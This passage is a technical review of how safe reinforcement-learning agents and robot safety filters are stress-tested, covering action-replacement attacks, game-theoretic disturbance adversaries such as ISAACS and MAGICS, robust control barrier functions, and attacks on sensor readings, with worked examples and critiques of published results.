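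AdvEx-RL did best, followed by Recovery RL, whose advantage was clearest at the higher attack rates. Plain SAC held up reasonably well despite having no safety measures. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the robustness it gained from training with the bonus for randomness. They report a survival fraction above 75% for AdvEx-RL, but the results section presents this as a minimum, while the abstract presents it as an average in tests that also changed the environment's dynamics. Those changes, ten times as large as the variation in training, made AdvEx-RL less safe too. With 100 episodes, each average can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

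A filter can also keep an agent safe by trapping it in a loop. The fallback policy moves the robot away from an obstacle, the task policy moves it back, and this repeats until time runs out, which counts as perfect survival. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes at attack rates from 0% to 100%, using a detector with a 20-step look-ahead, and found none. Their second score multiplies survival by how close the agent ends up to its goal, so it would also penalise an agent that stayed safe without making progress.

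### Attacking only where the risk is high

Many actions replaced at random do little harm. A drone in open air can easily correct one bad command, but the same command a metre from a wall may make it crash. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims the attack at states where the agent is already in danger. xSRL is mainly a tool for explaining an agent's behaviour to people, and the attack is a way of using those explanations to find weaknesses.

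They train a critic $Q^{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ that estimates the future safety cost if the agent's own task policy stays in control, so it measures the agent's ordinary risk and not its risk under a permanent takeover. A state counts as safety-critical if

$$Q^{\text{risk}}(s,a) > \varepsilon$$

for at least one action that the policy would choose there. They record 500 episodes, group similar states into clusters, and arrange the clusters in a graph that shows the average risk of each. They then run another 500 episodes in which AdvEx-RL's adversary takes over in the high-risk clusters.

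Shefin and colleagues report that the attack reduced the safety of a well-trained, unprotected SAC agent by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. If the agent survived nearly every episode when undisturbed, it survived roughly 28% of them under this attack. The 72% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the description of the experiment lists attack rates of 0, 25, 75 and 100%, but not 50%.

These rates also apply only to high-risk states. If an agent spends a fifth of its time in those states, a 50% rate replaces about 10% of its actions. That share changes during the test, because an attack can keep the agent in high-risk states or end the episode early. A 50% rate in xSRL therefore replaces a much smaller share of actions than a 50% rate in AdvEx-RL's own tests, so a tester who wants to compare them should count the actions replaced.

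The targeting was fairly coarse. For the unprotected agent, the risk values in the graph differed from the critic's estimates by a normalised error of 44.5%, so some attacks probably happened in states that were not very dangerous. Better targeting might do more harm with fewer replacements. The published comparison is also between different agents under the targeted attack, so it does not isolate the effect of targeting. To measure that effect, a tester would need an untargeted attack on the same agent with the same number of replaced actions.

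Shefin and colleagues then protected the agent without retraining its task policy, by adding a filter that uses $Q^{\text{risk}}$ to detect danger and AdvEx-RL's fallback policy to respond. This version was the safest of the four agents tested. The attack barely affected it and harmed the unprotected agent most. However, the test favoured the protected agent in two ways. The attack used the same adversary that the fallback policy had been trained to differ from, and the high-risk clusters came from the unprotected agent's graph. A protected agent can have its own weak points, such as states where the filter hands back control too early, and an attack planned on another agent's graph may never reach them.

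### Whether the filter acts before or after the replacement

How to interpret these results depends on whether the agent's action is replaced before or after the filter. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, so the shield cannot check an action substituted later. A post-shield takes the history, the current observation and the agent's chosen action, and returns the action to execute. AdvEx-RL and xSRL both use post-shields.

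Write $F$ for such a filter and $R$ for the random process that replaces an action at the given attack rate. The possible orders are

$$\tilde a_t = F(s_t, R(a_t)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde a_t = R(F(s_t, a_t)).$$

At an attack rate of 100%, the adversary replaces every action, so the task policy has no influence. If the filter checks the adversary's replacement actions, the test measures how well the alarm and fallback policy contain a constant attack. If the actions are replaced after the filter, the machine executes the adversary's actions unchecked. No part of the agent then affects the outcome, so every agent gets the same score apart from chance.

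Neither paper's main text states which order its experiments used, but Rahman and colleagues' results strongly suggest that the filter checked the adversary's replacement action. With the opposite order, every agent's score, including AdvEx-RL's, would have fallen towards the adversary's own as the rate rose. Instead, AdvEx-RL kept a clear lead, and the only baseline with a separate fallback policy came second, especially at high rates. The evidence from xSRL is weaker, because even at its 100% rate the agent stays in control outside the high-risk states, so agents could still differ there under either order. But Shefin and colleagues describe the filter as shielding high-risk states from attacks, which fits a filter that checks the adversary's actions.

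This order puts some of the baselines at a disadvantage. A method such as a reward penalty stores everything it has learned about safety in the task policy's network, and replacement bypasses that network. At a replacement rate of 80%, such an agent controls one step in five, while AdvEx-RL can veto the action at every step. Results at high rates therefore mostly show that an agent with a filter resists bad commands better than one without. They provide little evidence about which training method produces the safest policy. Low rates are better for that comparison because each policy still has most of the control. Two extra runs would make the whole curve easier to interpret, one with the adversary in sole control and no filter, and one with the fallback policy in sole control and no attack.

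Placing the replacement after the filter is still a useful test at low rates, because it measures how much margin the filter leaves. Take a car at speed $v$ that can brake or accelerate at a rate $u$. If the adversary makes it accelerate for a time $\tau$ before the brakes come on, the car needs an extra

$$2v\tau + u\tau^2$$

to stop. The braking car described earlier, with $v = 10$ and $u = 5$, normally stops in 10 metres. A single replaced step of a tenth of a second adds about 2 metres, and three in a row add 6.5. A filter that waits until exactly 10 metres remain will then fail after one replaced step.

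*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most existing post-shields, which filter the agent's chosen actions, interfere as little as possible and act only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action. It also proves that a system with the kind of filter it uses never violates its safety constraints if it starts in a suitable state. The proof assumes that the machine executes the actions the filter approves, so it doesn't cover actions that are changed after approval.

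In *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), the attacker corrupts a drone's memory and overwrites commands after the policy writes them and before the motors read them. The policy network is in read-only memory, but the commands change at every step, so they must be stored in writable memory. ASGARD puts a small network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor receives the possibly corrupted command and outputs a corrected one, using the drone's recent motion and a prediction of where the intended command should have taken it. This gives an attacker less time to tamper with a command, but an attacker who overwrote the monitor's output would bypass the monitor.

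A controller can sometimes counter corruption that enters after its last check, provided the attacker adds to the command instead of replacing it. If a constant error raises a command from 0.5 to 0.7, the controller can learn to send 0.3. Rajabinezhad and Zuo (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs*, build this kind of compensation into a controller that enforces safety through a barrier function, a function of the state that marks the edge of the safe set. They prove that the system returns to the safe set within a finite time even if the injected error keeps growing, as long as it grows no faster than exponentially. On a real machine, the controller could not compensate further once the motors reached their limits, and returning to the safe set would not undo a collision that happened outside it. If the attacker replaces the command entirely, the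 controller cannot compensate at all, because its command never reaches the motors.

### When replacement is realistic and when a small push is better

Full replacement corresponds most closely to a hijacked controller. Liu (2023), in *The Security and Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms*, describes an attacker who takes over one agent in a cooperating team. The attacker intercepts that agent's actions through hijacking, impersonation, or altering its messages in transit. A 100% attack rate makes sense as a test here because the other agents remain under their own control. The attacks cut the team's reward by 33% to 89.6%, and a safety version of the test could count collisions among the remaining agents.

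It is harder to find a real counterpart for a single machine whose actions are each replaced with a probability of, say, 50%. An intruder with full access to the motors has no reason to give back control on about half the steps. Random replacement is closer to an intermittent fault, such as interference on a control line, but a fault would not consistently produce the most dangerous command available. Actuator faults also tend to last. A jammed rudder stays at the same angle, and a dead motor stays off. A more faithful test would hold one action component at a fixed value for the rest of the episode and repeat this for each component. The sweep of attack rates is best treated as a stress test, which is useful for comparing filters under identical conditions but poor at predicting how often a machine will fail in service.

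Results also depend heavily on how many commands the attacker controls. Salehi and Pattabiraman's drone takes four commands: pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that scales its overall speed. When the attack corrupted one of them, an ordinary learned controller completed 40% of its missions, an existing controller hardened against falsified sensors completed 50%, and ASGARD completed 95% without a crash. When it corrupted all four, ASGARD completed 67% and the other two controllers failed every mission. Testing only one of these attacks would have hidden either the difference between the other two controllers or the drop in ASGARD's performance.

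Most other threats are better modeled as small changes to the agent's actions than as replacements. With wind, worn gears, a heavier load or a badly calibrated motor, the agent still controls the machine, but the machine responds slightly wrongly. Weighted mixing or a bounded addition to the command represents this kind of error. Deliberate attackers may prefer small changes too. Salehi and Pattabiraman point out that hardware safety interlocks are meant to catch catastrophic failures, such as the loss of a motor, and that a small, steady bias can pull a drone off its route without triggering them.

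## Disturbances learned in a game against the agent

A push too small to cause a failure by itself can still contribute to one later if the adversary anticipates how the agent will respond. Game theory defines the most harmful sequence of pushes exactly, by treating the agent and the disturbance as opponents in a zero-sum game scored by how close the system comes to its failure set. A computer can solve this game for systems with few state variables. For larger systems, reinforcement learning can produce a strong adversary, but usually without proof that it is the worst possible one.

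### The Isaacs equation and the robust safe set

Control engineers write $x$ for the state, $u$ for the controller's action and $d$ for the disturbance. The function $f$ gives the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$. The safety margin $g(x)$ is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere, so its sign is opposite to that of $h$ in the first section. For a robot approaching a wall, $g$ can be the distance to the wall.

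The score of a run is its smallest margin. (A sum of margins would let a long safe stretch make up for a crash.) The controller chooses a policy $\pi$ to make this score as large as possible, and the disturbance chooses a policy $\mu$ to make it as small as possible. The safety value of a starting state is the score when both play as well as they can:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} \min_{t \geq 0} \ g(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

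The smallest margin of a run is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards. Li and colleagues, whose cart-pole experiment appears in the first section, use this split to prove that $V$ satisfies the Isaacs equation, which bears the name of the game theorist Rufus Isaacs:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d} V(f(x,u,d)) \Big\}.$$

Here $u$ ranges over the actions available to the controller and $d$ over the disturbances within the bound. Because the minimum over $d$ comes after the maximum over $u$, the disturbance can depend on the controller's action in the same step. Real wind cannot, so the equation is conservative.

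The states with $V(x) \geq 0$ form the robust safe set. If $V(x) \geq 0$, the equation implies that $g(x) \geq 0$, so $x$ is not a failure. It also implies that some action keeps $V \geq 0$ at the next state under every disturbance within the bound. The same argument applies at every later state, so the controller can avoid failure forever. If $V(x) < 0$, then for every policy there is a disturbance within the bound that eventually makes the margin negative.

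To compute $V$, a solver can start with $V_0 = g$ and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, $V_k(x)$ is the best worst-case margin over the next $k$ steps. The values never increase between rounds, and they converge to $V$. Starting from $g$ matters because the equation has other solutions. For example, any constant lower than every margin also satisfies it, and if that constant is negative, every state counts as lost.

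### A robot braking towards a wall

Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1.0$ metre to stop. If a disturbance can push it towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.5, the net braking falls to 1.5, and the robot needs $2^2/(2 \times 1.5) = 1.33$ metres. If it starts 1.2 metres away, it can stop with 0.2 metres to spare without a disturbance. Under the worst-case disturbance, it hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second even if it brakes fully from the start.

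The safety value of this robot, at distance $p$ and approach speed $v$, is

$$V(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{3}.$$

At 1.2 metres and 2 metres per second, $V$ is −0.13, so the robot is 0.13 metres short of the distance it needs to stop against a full push. During a step of length $\delta$ with full braking and a full push, $p$ and $v^2/3$ both fall by $v\delta - 0.75\delta^2$, so $V$ does not change. A mistake by either side changes it. If the robot coasts for a tenth of a second while the push continues, $V$ falls by 0.27 metres. If the push stops for a tenth of a second while the robot brakes, $V$ rises by 0.06 metres, and after 0.3 seconds without a push the robot is back in the robust safe set.

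A robot that starts at 1.2 metres can therefore survive a random gust or a badly trained adversary, but only because the disturbance is weak. A better adversary would make it crash no matter what policy the robot followed.

### Which failures count against the policy

No policy can guarantee safety from a start outside the robust safe set, so failures from those starts are not evidence against the policy being tested. If three starts in ten lie outside the set, even a perfect controller may fail in 30% of episodes against the worst disturbance. Reporting only the overall failure rate therefore mixes the quality of the policy with the choice of starts.

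Failures from inside the set do count. Imagine a policy that never brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared. Against the same push it needs 4 metres to stop, so it crashes from a start 3 metres away, where full braking would have needed only 1.33. To find such weaknesses, a tester needs the worst disturbance for the particular policy under test:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \min_{\mu} \min_{t \geq 0} \ g(x_t) \leq V(x).$$

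Starts with $V(x) \geq 0$ and $V^{\pi}(x) < 0$ are the ones where the policy fails and a better policy would not.

Tests that start outside the set can still measure how severe a crash is. The robot that starts at 1.2 metres hits the wall at 0.6 metres per second with full braking, and would hit it at 2.3 metres per second without braking. A tester can report such impact speeds separately, without counting the crashes as avoidable.

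The set also depends on the disturbance bound, as the braking car's stopping distance did earlier. This dependence remains when the adversary is learned because, as Seo and Bajcsy point out, the disturbance policy is learned within a range that is set in advance. The safety value also assumes that the adversary can use the full range at every step. In *LEAP-CBF*, So and colleagues instead study the smallest total disturbance that can cause a failure.

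### From an exact solution to a learned one

A grid with 81 points per state variable has about 530,000 points for a three-variable system and more than $10^{68}$ for the 36-variable four-legged robots below. Exact solvers are practical only up to about five or six variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$.

Li and colleagues base their method on policy iteration. Each round computes the worst-case value of the current policy, then builds a new policy that picks the action with the best worst-case outcome in every state. They prove that this value never falls between rounds and converges to the best achievable value. The proof covers systems with finitely many states, where a computer can store a value for each, but not the neural-network version of the method.

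They therefore checked the network on a problem with a known answer. A point on a line must keep both its position and its speed between −2 and 2. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1, and the disturbance by up to 0.5. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$ without the disturbance and $v^2$ with it. At the top speed of 2, the distance with the disturbance is 4, the full width of the permitted range. The learned boundary of the safe set closely matched the exact one both with and without the disturbance.

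The Isaacs equation needs a change before reinforcement learning can use it, because repeated updates do not shrink errors reliably. Li and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d} V(f(x,u,d)) \right\}.$$

Each update now multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the updates converge to a single solution from any starting guess. This solution approaches the true $V$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For smaller $\gamma$ it gives too much weight to the present margin and can classify lost states as safe. If the braking robot takes a hundred steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, its start at 1.2 metres has a discounted value of about +0.3, but the true value is −0.13. With $\gamma = 0.9999$ the discounted value is close to −0.13. Anyone who uses a learned value to choose test starts should therefore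 check the discount factor.

### ISAACS and MAGICS

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train three networks together: a controller, a disturbance policy and a critic that estimates the safety value $Q(x,u,d)$ after a given action and disturbance. The controller and the disturbance play many simulated games, and the critic learns from the recorded steps. For a step that ends in state $x'$, the critic's training target is

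$$(1-\gamma)\,g(x') + \gamma \min\{ g(x'),\ Q(x',u',d') \},$$

where $u'$ and $d'$ are the choices of the two policies in $x'$. The controller then changes its weights to raise $Q$, and the disturbance policy changes its weights to lower it. A leaderboard ranks saved policies by playing them against one another.

Hsu and colleagues call the resulting controller "untrusted" and check it separately before relying on it. Their filter for an autonomous car simulates the car taking the proposed action once and then following the learned fallback policy. It surrounds the simulated path with regions the car could reach under disturbance and checks those regions for collisions.

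Training both sides at once can also fail to converge. Seo and Bajcsy note that the two policies can oscillate as each adapts to the other. For example, an adversary that always pushes a walking robot from the left teaches it to lean left. The adversary then does better by pushing from the right, so the robot learns to lean right and may forget how to resist pushes from the left.

In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) make two changes to reduce this problem. The disturbance policy learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to its best reply as the controller slowly changes. The critic's update also accounts for how both policies will respond to the new critic. This second change makes each update take about 1.8 to 5.5 times as much computation in the versions they recommend.

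They prove that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and the disturbance learns sufficiently faster than the controller. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the disturbance network's weights makes it more harmful, but a completely different attack might still do more harm. If the network has learned to trip a robot by pushing its front legs, small adjustments may never lead it to a more effective push at the hips.

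### The training partner can be a weak opponent

Wang and colleagues' own results show how much the choice of adversary matters. They trained controllers and disturbances for a pendulum with three methods and played every controller against every disturbance. A controller won a game if it swung the pendulum upright in good time and kept it within 10 degrees of vertical. The ablated method leaves out the critic's extra step, and the baseline also gives all the networks the same learning rate. These are the controllers' win rates for the versions built on SAC, the standard algorithm that AdvEx-RL also uses:

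| Controller | Against MAGICS disturbance | Against ablated disturbance | Against baseline disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.25% | 80.75% |
| Ablated | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Baseline | 61.25% | 60.25% | 80.25% |

The baseline controller won 80.25% of its games against the disturbance it trained with, and the MAGICS controller won 66.5% against its own, so testing only these pairings would have ranked the baseline first. But the baseline disturbance was weak, since every controller won at least 80% of its games against it. Against either of the other two disturbances, the baseline controller won only about 60% of its games, slightly less often than the MAGICS controller.

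The MAGICS disturbance was not the worst case for its own controller either. In the versions built on another algorithm, A2C, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of its games against the disturbance it trained with and 67.4% against the ablated disturbance. With 500 games per pairing, that gap is too large to be chance. The games measure success at a balancing task, but the same problem applies to safety tests, where testing an agent against its training partner can make it look more robust than it is.

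The remedy is to freeze the agent and train a new adversary against it. The agent is then a fixed part of the environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem and the two cannot oscillate. The new adversary may still miss the best attack, but training several from different random seeds reduces that risk.

Wang and colleagues also tested MAGICS on a real Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. They trained controllers with MAGICS and ISAACS in simulation against forces of up to 50 newtons, and then a person pulled on the robot from different angles. The MAGICS controller kept the robot up for the full 25 seconds despite a peak force above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS controller failed at a lower peak. The forces exceeded the training bound, which makes the MAGICS result more impressive. However, a person cannot repeat the pulls exactly, so the test is weak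 evidence for ranking the two methods.

### Safety adversaries and performance adversaries

In an early test with learned adversaries, Li, Hu and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, 2023) trained an agent called DRAC against one adversary that attacks safety by lowering the safety value and another that attacks the task by lowering the reward. DRAC seeks reward while staying inside its estimate of the robust safe set, but if it is outside the set, it only tries to limit how far it breaks the constraint.

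The evaluation covered six algorithms, each tested with no adversary, with the safety adversary and with the performance adversary. Each algorithm was trained with five seeds. The tasks were a cart-pole, a simulated racing car that must stay between two boundaries, and a two-legged walker that must keep its torso upright. On the racing car, for instance, the adversary could change each command by up to a quarter of the controller's maximum.

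Only DRAC and SAC-RIS, a version of DRAC without the performance adversary, stayed safe in all three conditions. Two standard safe-learning methods stayed safe without an adversary but violated the constraints under attack, even from the performance adversary, which aims to reduce reward. A method that trains against an adversary but treats safety only as a bonus in the reward violated the constraints heavily even without an attack, so robustness to one kind of adversary did not make up for the lack of an explicit safety constraint.

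As in the earlier cart-pole experiment, the test adversaries came from the new method's own training, which makes DRAC's result weaker evidence. The result for SAC-RIS is somewhat stronger evidence, because SAC-RIS had trained against a different safety adversary and had never encountered a performance adversary. The study is now most useful for its three-way comparison, which later tests can repeat with adversaries trained against each agent.

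### Robust Q-CBF

The most common filter switches to its fallback policy when the proposed action could lead to a state with $V < 0$. This works when $V$ is exact, but a small error in $V$ can make the filter switch too late. If the learned value for the braking robot is 5 centimetres too high, the filter may not switch until the robot is 5 centimetres past the last safe point, where the worst-case push drives it into the wall.

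Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, design a filter that intervenes earlier and more gently. Their robust Q-CBF picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

$$\min_{d} Q(x,u,d) \geq \beta(V(x)).$$

The function $\beta$ sets how much of the safety value must remain after one step. With $\beta(V) = 0.9V$, for example, an action may reduce the safety value by at most a tenth. The filter provably keeps the system in the robust safe set forever if $Q$ and $V$ are exact and the system starts inside the set.

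Searching over all disturbances would be too slow on a moving robot, so the practical version uses a learned policy to generate a disturbance in response to each action. Oh and colleagues train this policy against controllers saved from several training runs, which prepares it for actions that the controller it was originally trained with would never have taken.

They tested the filter on a simulated Go2. The adversary could apply up to 50 newtons of force anywhere on the torso, in any direction, and a run failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with robust Q-CBF, in 38% with the switching filter and in 16% with no filter. The switching filter also made the robot alternate between its two policies so rapidly that the robot often made little progress.

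The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although 50 trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. A more serious limitation is that the disturbance policy that attacked the robot was the same one that robust Q-CBF used to predict the attack. The filter therefore had an almost perfect forecast of each push, and an adversary trained from scratch against the filtered robot might do better. The result shows that the filter can defeat a strong attack that it predicts correctly, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that the filter does not predict.

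A second experiment used a stronger adversary on a simpler system, an inverted pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. Oh and colleagues froze each of three filtered controllers and computed the best disturbance against it on a grid. They then started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's claimed safe set. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in every run, including one that uses a rule of thumb and has no valid safety proof in this setting.

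This perfect score is weaker evidence for the two simpler filters, because each filter's starting states depended on its own claimed safe set. With the pendulum upright, the rule-of-thumb filter's set includes rotation speeds only up to 0.5 radians per second, and the set of the filter with a formal proof goes up to about 1.0. The true limit against the worst disturbance is about 3.0. The simpler filters therefore started from much easier states than robust Q-CBF, which started close to the true limit because its learned set nearly matched the true one. The scores would have been comparable if all the filters had started from the same states.

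### Opponents that played no part in training

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter against less familiar opponents in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained the filter with MAGICS, deployed it as a robust Q-CBF, and had two simulated Go2 robots compete to cross each other's line on a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The filtered robot faced eight opponents, which came from four other training methods, each with and without the same filter. It avoided safety violations in 90.0% of games.

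These opponents were trying to win, not to cause as many violations as possible. An exact filter that started inside its robust safe set would have stayed safe against all of them. The violations in the remaining 10% of games therefore suggest errors in the learned filter, unless those games began in states from which an opponent could have forced a collision. The 90% rate is not directly comparable with the 100% of Oh and colleagues, because racing an opponent is a different task from walking while being pushed.

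When a real robot played against a person, the method avoided violations in 8 of 10 games with the robot as attacker and 9 of 10 with the robot as defender. The person's movements were unlike anything in training, but ten games per role allow only a rough estimate of the violation rate.

Wu and colleagues also measure exploitability, the gap between the value of a game and the worst result that any opponent can impose on a policy. They can't test every opponent, so they use the worst result against the policies in their tournament. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because an opponent outside the tournament might do more damage. Similarly, the highest failure rate across a pool of adversaries in a safety test is a lower bound on the true worst-case rate.

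### When a simple pursuit rule beats the learned adversary

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned adversary with a rule that needs no training. In its Air3D task, one aircraft is the controller and tries to avoid a collision, while the other is the disturbance and pursues it. Both have a limited turn rate. The state has only three variables, so an exact solver can identify the starting states from which the first aircraft can escape any pursuit within the time horizon. A collision from one of these states counts against the controller or its filter. Air6D is the same game with six variables.

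ConDR learns a cautious safety value. An earlier method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time version of the Isaacs equation and penalises errors in both directions equally. The learned value is therefore often too high, and the filter treats some lost states as safe. ConDR mainly penalises errors that raise the value, and is trained to leave a small margin $\varepsilon$ on the safe side. An extra term in its training objective keeps it from classing every state as lost. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never exceeds the true value and falls below it by at most $\varepsilon$ times the remaining time, but the trained network only approximates that solution. On Air6D, DeepReach classed 1.23% of the lost states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR.

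A cautious value is also better for choosing test starts when no exact solution exists. If the value is too high, the test includes starts that no policy could survive and counts those failures against the agent, whereas too low a value only leaves out some fair starts.

In the tests, the first aircraft flew straight unless its filter intervened. The pursuit rule turned the second aircraft towards the first as fast as possible. The learned adversary used the worst disturbance according to one fixed DeepReach network, whichever filter was under test. MADR is a version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated runs. The table gives collision rates from verified starts, averaged over five training seeds for Air3D and three for Air6D, with 400 starts per seed:

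| Filter | Air3D, pursuit rule | Air3D, learned adversary | Air6D, pursuit rule | Air6D, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 9.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| ConDR | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| ConDR with MADR | 7.7% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 11.8% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every column, with almost no increase in how often the filter intervened. The learned adversary was usually much stronger than the pursuit rule. On Air6D it caused nearly four times as many collisions against ConDR, so testing with the pursuit rule alone would have made the filter look far safer.

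The exception is DeepReach on Air3D, where the pursuit rule caused collisions in 4.6% of runs and the learned adversary in 4.0%. These averages are too close to show which was stronger overall, because the learned adversary's rate had a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points across the five seeds. However, the pursuit rule must have caused more collisions in at least one seed. Given its mean and standard deviation, the learned adversary's rate must have been about 2% or less in at least one seed, while the pursuit rule's rates, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, must all have been about 3.5% or higher.

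A worst-case adversary would do at least as well as any fixed rule from the same starts, since it could copy the rule. The learned adversary was therefore probably not the worst case for that seed, and the other nine comparisons do not prove that it was the worst case elsewhere. One likely reason is that the adversary plans against an aircraft that evades as well as the DeepReach network estimates is possible, whereas the real one flies straight until its filter intervenes.

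Simple rules are therefore worth including alongside learned adversaries, particularly because they need almost no compute. The fairest way to combine the results is to count a start as failed if any adversary causes a failure from it. For DeepReach on Air3D, the combined rate would be between 4.6%, if the learned adversary and the rule mostly caused collisions from the same starts, and 8.6%, if they never did.

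## Disturbances to what the agent observes

A speed sensor that reads slightly low can make a car break the speed limit even when no outside force disturbs the car. Suppose the limit is 1.5 metres per second and the policy holds the measured speed at 1.48. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low, the true speed settles at 1.53, and the car breaks the limit at every step from then on. The motors and the physics work normally, and the policy responds to the reading as it learned to.

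### How a false reading causes a violation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation its usual formal model. Their example is a car that plans its route by GPS and hits a wall because its true position differs from the measured one. The adversary passes on a reading $\tilde s_t$ that differs from the true state $s_t$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The reading does not change the physical state, so it can do harm only through the action. If the policy is not random, the adversary can choose from the actions

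$$\Omega(s) = \{\pi(\tilde s) : \|\tilde s - s\| \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

An adversary that disturbs observations can usually choose from a much narrower range of actions than one that replaces actions outright. The range depends on how sharply the policy's action changes between nearby readings. If the policy steers hard left at one reading and hard right at a nearby one, the adversary can cause either, whereas it has little choice if the policy changes its action gradually.

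Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that changing the reading by some amount changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $L$ times that amount. Falsifying a single reading then raises the expected cost by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\, C\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $C$ is the largest cost of a single step and $p$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. They take the $p$ term as a reason to keep a distance from unsafe states. But with the discount factor of 0.995 in their experiments, the other term in the brackets is 199 and $p$ is at most 1, so keeping a distance hardly lowers the bound. A smoother policy, with a smaller $L$, lowers it in direct proportion.

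A safety filter may not help if it reads the same falsified sensor as the policy. In the speeding example, such a filter would also receive a reading of 1.48 metres per second. A filter with a separate speed sensor could detect the violation, so evaluators have to specify which components receive the false reading.

### What the adversary maximises

One objective is to change the agent's action as much as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities at the false and true readings:

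$$\max_{\tilde s} \ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big].$$

This objective does not account for danger. For example, the largest change to a fast car's action might be to brake, which could make the car safer.

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward objectives use a critic for cost, $Q_c$, and one for reward, $Q_r$:

$$\max_{\tilde s} \ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\tilde s} \ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

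The agent chooses its action from the false reading, but the critic evaluates that action in the true state. These critics evaluate actions as if the agent will receive true readings from the next step on. The attack therefore does not plan a sequence of false readings, and an adversary that did might do more harm.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study errors that build up over time. They limit how much the error can change between steps and let that limit grow during the attack, as in a drifting sensor. They argue that defences designed for separate errors at each step do not cover this case. If a drifting error also stays within $\varepsilon$, a worst-case adversary with the same $\varepsilon$ could already have produced it, so the defences that miss this case are probably those trained only against attacks that look one step ahead.

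The older, reward-focused work includes *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which defines the optimal adversary as the one that minimizes the agent's return. Liu and colleagues tried a minimum-reward attack on four tasks. On Car-Run, it reduced the reward by 11% and the safety cost to zero. On the other three, the average cost stayed below 1.2, against a limit of 5. A tester who used only this attack would have concluded that the agents were robustly safe.

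### Why maximising reward can cause violations

Liu and colleagues prove that a maximum-reward attack causes violations whenever it raises the reward of an optimal agent, meaning one that earns as much reward as possible within its cost budget. Under attack, the agent behaves like some other policy. If that policy earns more reward, it must exceed the budget, because otherwise it would have been the better choice.

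In the Run and Circle tasks, the agent can get more reward just past the safety boundary, by exceeding the speed limit in Run or following the target circle out of the safe region in Circle. A small error in its measured speed or position is enough to make it cross that boundary.

The experiments attacked agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts the penalty on safety cost during training. Every attack had the same disturbance bound, 0.05 per component for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged "ant". The table gives the average safety cost per episode, over five training seeds with 50 episodes each, and the change in reward under the maximum-reward attack:

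| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 184.0 | 184.1 | +11% |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 | +4% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 | +2% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | −34% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | −83% |
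| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | +24% |

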